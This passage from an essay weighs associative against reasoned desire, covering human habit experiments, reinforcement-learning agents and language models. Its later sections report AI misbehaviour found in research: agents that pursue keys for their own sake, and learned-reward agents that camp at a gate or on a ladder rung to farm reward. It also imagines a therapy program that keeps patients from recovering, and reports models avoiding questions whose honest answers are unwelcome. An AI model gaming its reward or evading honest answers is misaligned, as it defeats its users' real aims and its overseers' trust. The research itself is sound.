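The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Similarly, *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports that five times as much avoidance practice had no effect, but all of it took place in one session. As with the rats, success would not have shown that anyone had acquired a new desire.

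### Habits, or food that people still wanted

Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's experiment with 306 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, report that the length of training made no reliable difference in any of their five samples. But individuals fell into two groups. About 94 people had clearly cut back on pressing for the snack they were full of, and the other 212 had hardly changed. The proportions were similar after one day of training and after three.

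Pool and colleagues suggest that most people had formed a habit on the first day, so two more days could add little. They also looked at 199 people who had filled in questionnaires about stress and anxiety. Those who scored low on worry and related feelings did respond less to the change in the snack's value after longer training, as Tricomi's participants had. Those who scored high seemed to act out of habit from the start. Anxious people may avoid volunteering for brain scans, which could explain why Tricomi found an effect and others didn't. The difference between low and high scorers was an exploratory finding in a subset of the sample, so it needed a further test.

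Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found no such effect of stress, and they offer a different explanation for the 212. They think most of these people still wanted the snack. Someone full of M&Ms knows that nobody will make them eat the ones they win now, and they may want some later. Others might press because they are bored, or because they assume the experimenter wants a high score. All of these people have a reason for pressing, but the experimenter would classify their pressing as habit.

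To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After training, they changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss, which nobody has a reason to save for later. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. These 71 included 40 of the 52 people who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If one day of practice were enough to create a strong habit, three days would be unlikely to leave people more flexible.

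They also reanalyzed Pool's data and data from another repetition of the experiment. People whose liking for the snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Either leftover liking is a small part of the explanation, or a rating of how pleasant a snack is is a poor measure of how much someone wants to win it. The second is quite possible, since how much people like something can differ from how much they want it.

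Wood and colleagues, who argue against the view that habits depend on goals, worry that a determined opponent can always explain someone's persistence by claiming to find a hidden goal. The claim about leftover desire is better than most such explanations, because it predicted that people would stop once the experimenters made the outcome properly unattractive, and most of them did.

An action can also look like a habit when the person lacks a belief about what it produces. In a task like the coin game, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often respond for outcomes that have lost their value. According to de Wit and colleagues, the patients who did this most knew least about which response produced which outcome, but how well they knew which response went with which picture was unrelated to how often they did it. They may have kept responding because they did not know which outcome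 they would get.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded 16 of their original 123 participants because they could not match the pictures to the outcomes. This was sensible given what the experiment was testing, since nobody can give up an outcome they have not connected with the picture. But it is a problem for anyone looking for desires without beliefs, because any participant who pressed without a belief about what pressing led to was probably among those 16.

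### When there is no time to think

Vázquez-Millán's group accepts that people form habits. They think that people can override a habit if they have a moment to think, and that people in the snack experiments could take as long as they liked. They cite an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, in which people learned responses to four pictures over either one session or four days. Two of the pictures then required a different response. People who had practised for four days made the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

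*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a similar pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours. Those who had practised one set extensively tended to use it when they responded within about half a second to a second. When they took two and a half to three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared.

People with a little more time got the answer right, so an outdated belief doesn't explain these mistakes well. A propositional theorist could reply that the old belief comes to mind faster than the new one. That may be true, but a belief that guides someone for only the first second, against what they know, works much like a habit.

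Other recent attempts have had mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used the other standard test, in which the reward stops depending on the action, and did not detect habits after three days of training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports more success with a phone app. It argues that laboratory studies fit practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room, while everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar surroundings.

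### Cues for food that people no longer want

Sometimes a picture or a place seems to draw people towards a food they have had enough of. De Wit and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Poppy Watson and others in which people could press a left key for popcorn and a right key for M&Ms. When they saw a picture that had previously come with popcorn, they favoured the left key, even when they no longer wanted popcorn. Without the pictures, they pressed less often for whichever snack they had gone off.

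The second result shows that these people knew which key produced which snack and could act on what they wanted. The picture changed their behaviour without changing that knowledge or ability. This effect is the human counterpart of the specific transfer that Lingawi's group found in rats that were full.

Participants might have taken the picture as a hint that the popcorn key was the one that would produce a reward, which is a reasonable guess in a psychology experiment. But that belief would give them a reason to press the key only if they still wanted a little popcorn, so the explanation has to assume both the belief and the desire. An experimenter could remove the belief by telling people that the pictures have nothing to do with which key produces a reward. If the bias then disappeared, the belief was probably causing it.

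Smokers who have just smoked are a clear case of leftover desire. Lee Hogarth and Henry Chase found that these smokers kept responding at a high rate for cigarettes when they saw tobacco cues. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out, the smokers knew they would soon want another cigarette.

In a field experiment that de Wit's group discusses, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of this habit did not predict how much people ate. Stocking up for later does not explain the cinema result, because people were eating the popcorn there and could taste it.

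Still, the cinema may have made people reach for the box without making them want the popcorn more. To show that people had come to desire the cue itself, as Burke's rats seemed to, an experimenter would have to test whether they would work to see the picture.

### Learning what to aim for

The best evidence that reward can give people new aims comes from a different kind of experiment, a game that took more than one step. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people choose a goal by something like habit and then plan how to reach it, and they used the game to test this idea.

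A simplified game with invented numbers shows how an experimenter can separate the choice of a goal from the choice of a route. On each round, the player presses one of two buttons, which the game picks from a set of four. Buttons 1 and 2 usually lead to a blue room, and buttons 3 and 4 to a red room, but every button has a one in five chance of leading to a green room instead. Each room pays points, and the player currently expects 4 points from each.

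The player presses button 1, hoping for the blue room, but lands in the green room and wins 10 points. On the next round, the player chooses between buttons 2 and 3.

Suppose the player learns at a rate of 0.5, and so now expects 7 points from the green room. A planner calculates that button 2 is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6. Button 3 is worth the same because it is just as likely to lead to the green room, so the win gives the planner no reason to prefer either button. A player with a cached value for each button has raised the value of button 1, but that button isn't available, and the win didn't change the values of the other two.

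A player who stores a value for aiming at each room will behave differently. This player was aiming for the blue room when the points arrived, so the value of aiming for blue rises from 4 to 7. The player aims for blue again and works out that button 2 now leads there.

| How the player decides | Value of button 2 | Value of button 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from the expected points | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Caches a value for each button | 4 | 4 |
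| Caches a value for each goal, then plans | 7 | 4 |

Only the third player has any reason to press button 2. If the green room had taken points away, that player would have turned to the red room and pressed button 3.

Cushman and Morris found that people do select goals in this way without being told to. A reward made people more likely to pursue the same goal again, even when planning gave them no reason to. Neither reinforcement nor planning could have produced this alone, because players needed reinforcement to prefer the blue room and planning to find the right button when it was not the one they had pressed last time.

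This player resembles the mixed agent that planned its way to the lit room, except that the mixed agent learns a room's value by entering it. In the example, the player never reached the blue room on the round that mattered, so a cached value for that room would not have changed. The player instead learned to value aiming for the room, because the points followed the aim. In ordinary life, people who aim for something they can easily get usually get it, so aiming and getting rarely occur separately.

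The experiment suggests that reward can make someone's desire for a means stronger than their beliefs justify. It doesn't show that reward can create the desire without any supporting belief, because such players presumably believe that all the rooms, including the blue one, lead to points.

A hidden belief might explain even the extra strength, if the player concluded from the win that the blue buttons lead to the green room more often than the red ones do. One round would barely change a careful planner's estimate. If 20 of the last 100 rounds with blue buttons had ended in the green room, one more would raise the estimate from 20% to 20.8%, and the value of button 2 from 4.60 to 4.62. But people are not always careful, and a player might just feel that blue was lucky. A propositional theorist would count that hunch as a belief. An experimenter could not tell from players' choices whether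 they had it, and would need to ask them, or explain the odds and see whether they still returned to blue.

Players might also have chosen without a goal, if they had learned that buttons 1 and 2 belong together and some of the credit for one had spread to the other. An experimenter could check this by announcing after the win that buttons 2 and 3 had swapped, so that button 3 now led to the blue room. A player guided by the spread of credit would still favor button 2, whereas a player aiming for the blue room would press button 3.

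More generally, people might not use cached values at all. Someone who always drives home the same way might have planned the whole route as a unit, and would then look as if they had learned a value for each turn. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to distinguish cached values from planned sequences and found evidence that the same people used both. This makes it more plausible that cached values could also guide the choice of goals.

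Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, asked whether goals can become habits in a stricter sense. On each trial, 86 people saw a cloud of moving shapes and had to judge its colour, shape or direction of movement, depending on a symbol in the middle. For each person, correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one of these rules and 15% of the time under the other two.

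After a six-minute break, the researchers told everyone that there would be no more rewards but asked them to keep trying. People were still slightly faster and more accurate on the rule that had been highly rewarded. Someone who got 74% of answers right on the other rules would have got about 77% right on this one. A true habit should have made the other rules harder to use when the highly rewarded rule was competing with them, but people did not reliably find them harder.

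People had just heard that the rewards were over, so they probably weren't acting on an outdated belief about pay. They may have found a better way to apply the rule while it was rewarded, although Ballard and colleagues saw no sign that they had improved faster on it during training. But a symbol determined which rule they used, so they never chose one themselves. The experiment therefore shows that reward makes a goal easier to carry out, but is only weak evidence that people came to want it.

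### Which options come to mind

Past reward can also influence people before they compare ways to reach a goal. Suppose a host is planning dinner for a friend who can't eat dairy. She first thinks of lasagne, because guests have usually liked it. She sees at once that her friend can't eat it and thinks of something else.

*Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments, some about food. Whether an option came to mind depended largely on how good it had been in general, and how good it was for the task at hand then guided the final choice. Options with a high general value kept occurring to people even when they were plainly unsuitable.

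The host's beliefs about the dinner are correct, so an outdated belief does not explain why she thought of lasagne. But she may also believe, correctly, that lasagne is usually a success, and that belief could have brought it to mind. The result is therefore consistent with the propositional account. It is also consistent with the view that people have no associative desires, because thinking of a dish is different from wanting to serve it.

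But the finding complicates the idea of a reasoned desire. A reasoner can only choose among the means she has thought of. Suppose a curry would have suited her friend best but never occurred to her. Her desire to serve a stir-fry could follow from her beliefs and still depend a good deal on which dishes had been rewarding in the past. A later dissertation, *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022), applied the same idea to thinking more widely and treated mental operations themselves as things that reward can reinforce.

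### Activities that become ends

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues proposed in 2018 that people come to do an activity for its own sake when they experience it as one with its goal. They called this means-ends fusion. A woman might take up running to feel fit and later no longer experience running and feeling fit as separate. According to the theory, this happens more easily if the activity has repeatedly and immediately led to the goal, and if it serves no other goal.

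Timing and repetition also matter in conditioning, so the theory can be read as a human version of Papineau's story about the rock. The runner's desire could also be explained by a belief that running is part of being fit, rather than a means to it. She would then want to run because she wants to be fit, much as someone who wants to dance wants to move their feet. A propositional theorist could easily accept this explanation.

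Asking her would not settle the matter, because she would probably say in either case that she just likes running. Waiting to see whether she gave up running once it stopped keeping her fit would not help much either, because, like Allport's banker at sea, she would still get fresh air and company.

A duller activity would make a better test. An experimenter could pay people to copy numbers into a table, some after each page and others the same total at the end of the week. She would then tell everyone that the payments had stopped, check that they believed her, and leave them in a room with more pages and something else to do. If the people who had been paid page by page did more copying, their beliefs about the money could not explain the difference.

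## Artificial agents trained by reward

An experimenter who pays people to copy numbers can't look inside them to see whether copying has acquired a value of its own, but she can come close to doing this with an artificial agent. She knows its learning rule, can record every reward it receives, and can read and alter the numbers that produce its choices. She can also copy the agent. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an identical copy that missed some experience is an ideal comparison, because the experience is the only difference. For example, she could make juice worthless to one copy, leave the other alone, and return both to the same fork.

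We can't determine whether an artificial agent wants something just by knowing exactly what it computes. But people who disagree about whether it does can at least agree on what happens inside it, which is rarely possible with a rat.

### Agency without looking ahead

Dretske's theory of desire is part of a wider account of agency, in which an agent learns to connect an inner state with a movement. Butlin (2022) objects in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this account counts too many things as agents. His example is AlexNet, a program that researchers trained by giving it pictures and then the correct labels. It comes to enter a certain state when it receives a picture of a panda, and it learns to answer "panda" partly because that state correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

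Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it meets next, and it learns to exploit this. The cached learner at the fork gets no immediate reward for turning left, but it learns to turn left because that leads to the juice. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and he counts anything that learns to behave this way as an agent in a minimal sense. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

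An agent can learn from later consequences in several ways. A planner uses its model to predict where its actions will lead, while a cached learner passes credit back from the juice to the turn. An agent using a third method, Monte Carlo control, goes through the whole maze many times and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing where the action led. Butlin counts all three as agents. On his view, an agent can turn left for the sake of juice even if nothing in it represents juice, because "for the sake of" describes how it came to turn left. Hume would have required more, since such an agent will keep turning left for a while after the juice has lost its appeal.

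Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also recognises a more demanding kind of agency. Agents that search ahead using a model of their surroundings can do what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The planner at the fork would qualify, but the cached learner would be an agent only in the minimal sense.

It makes sense to distinguish desires learned by association from desires reached by reasoning, because an agent can apply a reason to a new case. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that knows how to reach a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and also by way of a small pink one. If the rat now wants all three, averaging the two paths might take it straight to the large cheese and past both small ones. It has to combine the goals before working out a path. An agent that has stored only tendencies to turn left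 or right can't do this, because it has no goals to combine.

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin (2025) argue that even model-free agents can have intent. They accept that this sounds odd, because we usually suppose that someone who intends a result has planned for it and knows something about causes, whereas a model-free agent responds quickly and automatically. In their favour, people often act intentionally without planning. A goalkeeper who dives to her left intends to stop the ball, though she had no time to work anything out. But she would not dive if she had heard the referee stop play, whereas a model-free agent might have to dive several times without reward before it stopped. If intending a result only requires having learned to act in ways that bring it about, the model-free agent intends to get the juice. If it also requires being ready to stop on finding out that the act no longer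 works, the agent intends at most to turn left.

Butlin's emphasis on history has the stranger consequence that two programs can behave alike even though only one is an agent. Suppose engineers record what a reward-trained agent does in every situation and then train a second program to copy it, as they would train AlexNet. Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to where actions lead. Ludwig's man who has existed for five minutes is again a reason to doubt that agency depends on history. History also doesn't matter for predicting whether an agent will stop turning left once the juice is worthless, because two agents with the same internal workings will do the same thing, however they came to have them.

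### Keys without chests

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the best-known artificial agents that seem to want a means for its own sake. The agents were placed in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. They got a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then put the agents in mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept gathering keys they could not use.

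The agents seem to have treated keys as something to reach. They found their way to keys in mazes they had never seen, so they weren't just repeating a fixed series of movements. But researchers normally switch off an agent's learning before a test like this. The agent then can't lose its attraction to keys, however many useless ones it finds, whereas Papineau's animal would have had a chance to lose interest.

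Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something similar but weaker in a language model that had to move through a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and three quarters of those went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. In another grid, which had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67% of runs. This preference is clearer, but it may be reasonable, because the instructions explained what keys were for and an agent that isn't sure whether it will need a key loses little by choosing the path with one.

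### Treating a means as an end

Langosco's agents had the right reward but learned to pursue something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies agents whose reward is itself wrong, because it credits a means with the value of the end it leads to.

Engineers often can't write down what people want, so they use a program that infers a reward function from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

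A common method of learning rewards cannot tell these cases apart. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the program assumes that they favour the clip with more reward in it. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. They may choose a clip because it ends somewhere promising, and the program then concludes that being there is a reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people make enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the same as the expected value, apart from a constant. Whatever people valued only as a means, the agent now has a reason to seek for itself. Longer clips produce a mixture, which in the simplest case has this form:

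c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V(s)

Here r(s) is the true reward of state s, V(s) is the state's expected value, and r̂(s) is the learned reward. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two are confused in the learned reward. The constants c (positive) and k allow for a change of scale, since only the ranking of behaviour matters and, as Abel and Ho put it, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

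A small β may be useful, because a reward for getting closer gives an agent something to learn from before it first succeeds, but such rewards can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its destination because they had rewarded it for moving closer. A year later Andrew Ng and colleagues published a safe way to reward progress, which in effect cancels the reward for moving forward if the agent moves back again.

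Marklund and colleagues use an example with only three states to show how little confusion it takes. We can picture the states as a field, a gate and an orchard. The field has a reward of 0. Each time the agent tries to leave the field, it has a small probability ε of reaching the gate, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay and receive −1 again, or go on to the orchard, which has a large reward M and leads back to the field.

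Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the field, and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Staying at the gate forever earns −1 per step, the worst it can do. But the gate is extremely valuable as a means, because the orchard comes next. If we set V at 0 for the field, it is about 97 for the gate and 99 for the orchard. Adding a small fraction of the gate's value to its reward of −1 would make that reward positive.

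| β | Learned reward at the gate | Learned reward per step, going round | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Goes round | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Goes round | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays at the gate | −1 |
| 0.10 | 8.81 | 1.07 | Stays at the gate | −1 |

Once β passes a threshold just over 0.02, the agent does better by its own measure collecting a small reward at every step than a large one every hundred steps or so. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, a β of about 0.002 would be enough.

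The example is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the orchard often and can stay as long as it likes at the gate, which is useful as a means but unrewarding in itself. If the agent needed only two tries on average to reach the gate, β would have to be about 0.58 before it stopped there. If it had to leave the gate after one step, it could collect the gate's false reward only by going round, which is what people wanted anyway.

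In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play video games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and any chance of more reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually for longer. A program that has learned to treat each short success as a reward might keep setting one-minute exercises, because a patient who recovers no longer needs the program. The program's makers would presumably notice and fix this, but the reward might then favour some other intermediate step. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact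 mixtures of r and V. The game and the therapy program make the danger plausible but don't show how common it is.

The agent at the gate resembles Papineau's animal at the rock, except that the gate carries a reward for the agent and not just a cached value. A cached value would fall each time the agent stayed at the gate and did not reach the orchard, but the reward does not. Even if the agent is a perfect planner that knows exactly where the orchard is, it will stay at the gate, like the shipwrecked miser who never loses interest in his coins. Rigoli proposed that cached values can enter an animal's reward function, and here a learning program has put people's expectations into an agent's. The agent is fixated on the gate because the program misread people's reasons for a perfectly reasonable preference, not because the agent formed an association of its own.

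### Plans in an agent trained without a model

For a learner that stores a single number for each action, "model-free" describes both how it learns and how it chooses. A large neural network can be model-free in how it learns but not in how it chooses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, over 250 million moves. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

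Bush and colleagues said that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity at each square which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. These did far better than classifiers given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

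The routes also changed as the network worked, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes replaced a short route with a longer one when the short one was blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a similar benefit from extra thinking time, which raised the rate at which such networks solve puzzles by 4.7%.

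Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acted on its plans by changing them. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the agent as never taking the short route and as taking the first step of the long one. The agent then took the long route in up to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when the researchers altered the same part of the network with random patterns. When they did the same with routes for boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

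This is good evidence that the agent looks ahead, even though its designers gave it no model for doing so. The agent may therefore meet Butlin's condition for acting for reasons. The evidence also means we can't infer that an agent's desires are associative just because it learned by model-free methods.

But the agent may be flexible only about routes. It adjusts its plans when walls appear or disappear, as an animal with either kind of desire would. Bush and colleagues did not test what happens when a target loses its value. Every target in training was worth filling, so the agent might keep planning how to fill a target that now carried a penalty. It would then resemble the mixed agent that planned its way to the lit room.

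### What language models value as a means

A language model's training is an even poorer guide to what kind of desires it has, if it has any. In 2022 Butlin argued that models such as GPT-3 were not agents because they had learned only to predict the next word, and their predictions had not affected what they saw next during training. Developers now also train models on long tasks in software environments and reward them based on how the whole task turns out. Models trained this way seem to meet his condition for agency.

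Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model may give the response that its training text makes likely, without any process like the one that produces the response in people. Even in people, the same response can have different sources. In an experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps, people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told about the shocks did not react.

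Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models value some situations for what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two possible beginnings and two possible endings. For example, one beginning might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two situations they preferred, and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each situation. If a model values the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0, and cares about the beginnings only as means, it should value the beginnings at 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

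The pattern fits stored values as well as it fits reasoned desire. A cached learner with long experience of both beginnings would also value them at about 7 and 2, because that is how well they have usually turned out. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could tell the model that the usual connection has reversed, check that it accepts this, and ask for its preference again. A model that derives its preference from the connection should now prefer the other beginning.

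The fitted values may also be less orderly than they look. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote better and worse versions of each. Improving an outcome should never make a model choose it less often. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41% of comparisons, and in 59% when it could reason first. The test is strict, since one small reversal counts as a failure. But the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, so greater scale did not bring greater coherence.

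A preference may also fail to motivate. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome high in the model's own ranking only 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred the work written under a plain instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time.

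The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and someone who thinks an offer is fictional has no reason to work harder for the outcome, even if they want it. But the models did write worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring it. The most natural reading is that a model can rank an outcome highly without being disposed to bring it about. On the most widely held theory of desire, only that disposition counts as wanting.

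Some evidence suggests that a language model can become attached to a means while it works. *Technical Report* (2025) describes agents that had to pursue an instrumental goal before returning to their main one. The longer they spent on the instrumental goal, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from their original one. Most of the agents whose stated goals changed described a mixture of the two. This slightly resembles what happened to Gay's miser. But if the change depends only on the text in the agent's context, a new conversation will remove it, whereas the miser's desire for money lasts from one day to the next.

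### Whether satisfying a cached value does any good

Many philosophers think a person's life goes better when they get what they want. If that is right and artificial agents have desires, satisfying those desires might be good for them. This raises the question of whether a cached value counts as a desire.

Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires toward well-being. Otherwise a man who wanted a coin just to buy an apple would benefit once from the coin and again from the apple. Cached values would make this double counting worse. After long training, the left turn, the lit room and the juice are each worth 10 to the cached learner. If reaching each one did the agent 10 units of good, one trip would do it 30, and an engineer could increase the total as much as she liked by dividing the passage into more stages. It seems better to count only the juice, unless the room has become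 an end in itself.

No such double counting arises for Marklund's agent, because its reward function makes being at the gate an end in itself. If satisfying that function is good for the agent, its life at the gate is going about as well as it can, although it is doing the opposite of what people wanted. It is unclear how good that life is in absolute terms, since multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would not change the agent's behavior.

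The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that even among desires for ends, only those that involve being genuinely attracted to something matter for welfare. A father who goes to a dull school meeting wants to go in the sense that he is motivated to, but in another sense he doesn't want to go at all, because nothing about it appeals to him. This distinction would explain why turning on radios seems to do Radioman no good. A cached value, as described so far, is just a number that steers choices, so it seems to involve motivation without attraction.

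Most evidence about what language models want also concerns desires learned by association. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues treat a preference as a disposition to choose, so they don't have to decide whether the models feel anything.

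Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that some existing AI systems may have welfare. Their main candidates are language agents, which use a language model to store memories, make plans and act on them. They argue that these agents have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories, so a desire theorist should accept that things can go well or badly for them. They also argue that welfare doesn't require consciousness.

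The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for an agent that has no experiences, however well it plans. Heathwood's restriction to desires that involve attraction seems to support this objection, because attraction sounds like a feeling. A defender can reply that satisfying a desire need not involve feeling anything. Many desire theorists think that if a woman wants her children to flourish after her death, it is good for her if they do. But she was conscious when she formed the desire, so the example doesn't show that something that was never conscious could benefit.

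Even if consciousness is not required, the cached learner is a much weaker candidate than a language agent. It has no beliefs about where its actions lead, and there is little reason to think entering the lit room benefits it. It is harder to deny that the juice benefits it, because on the reward theory of desire, juice is the kind of thing the learner wants.
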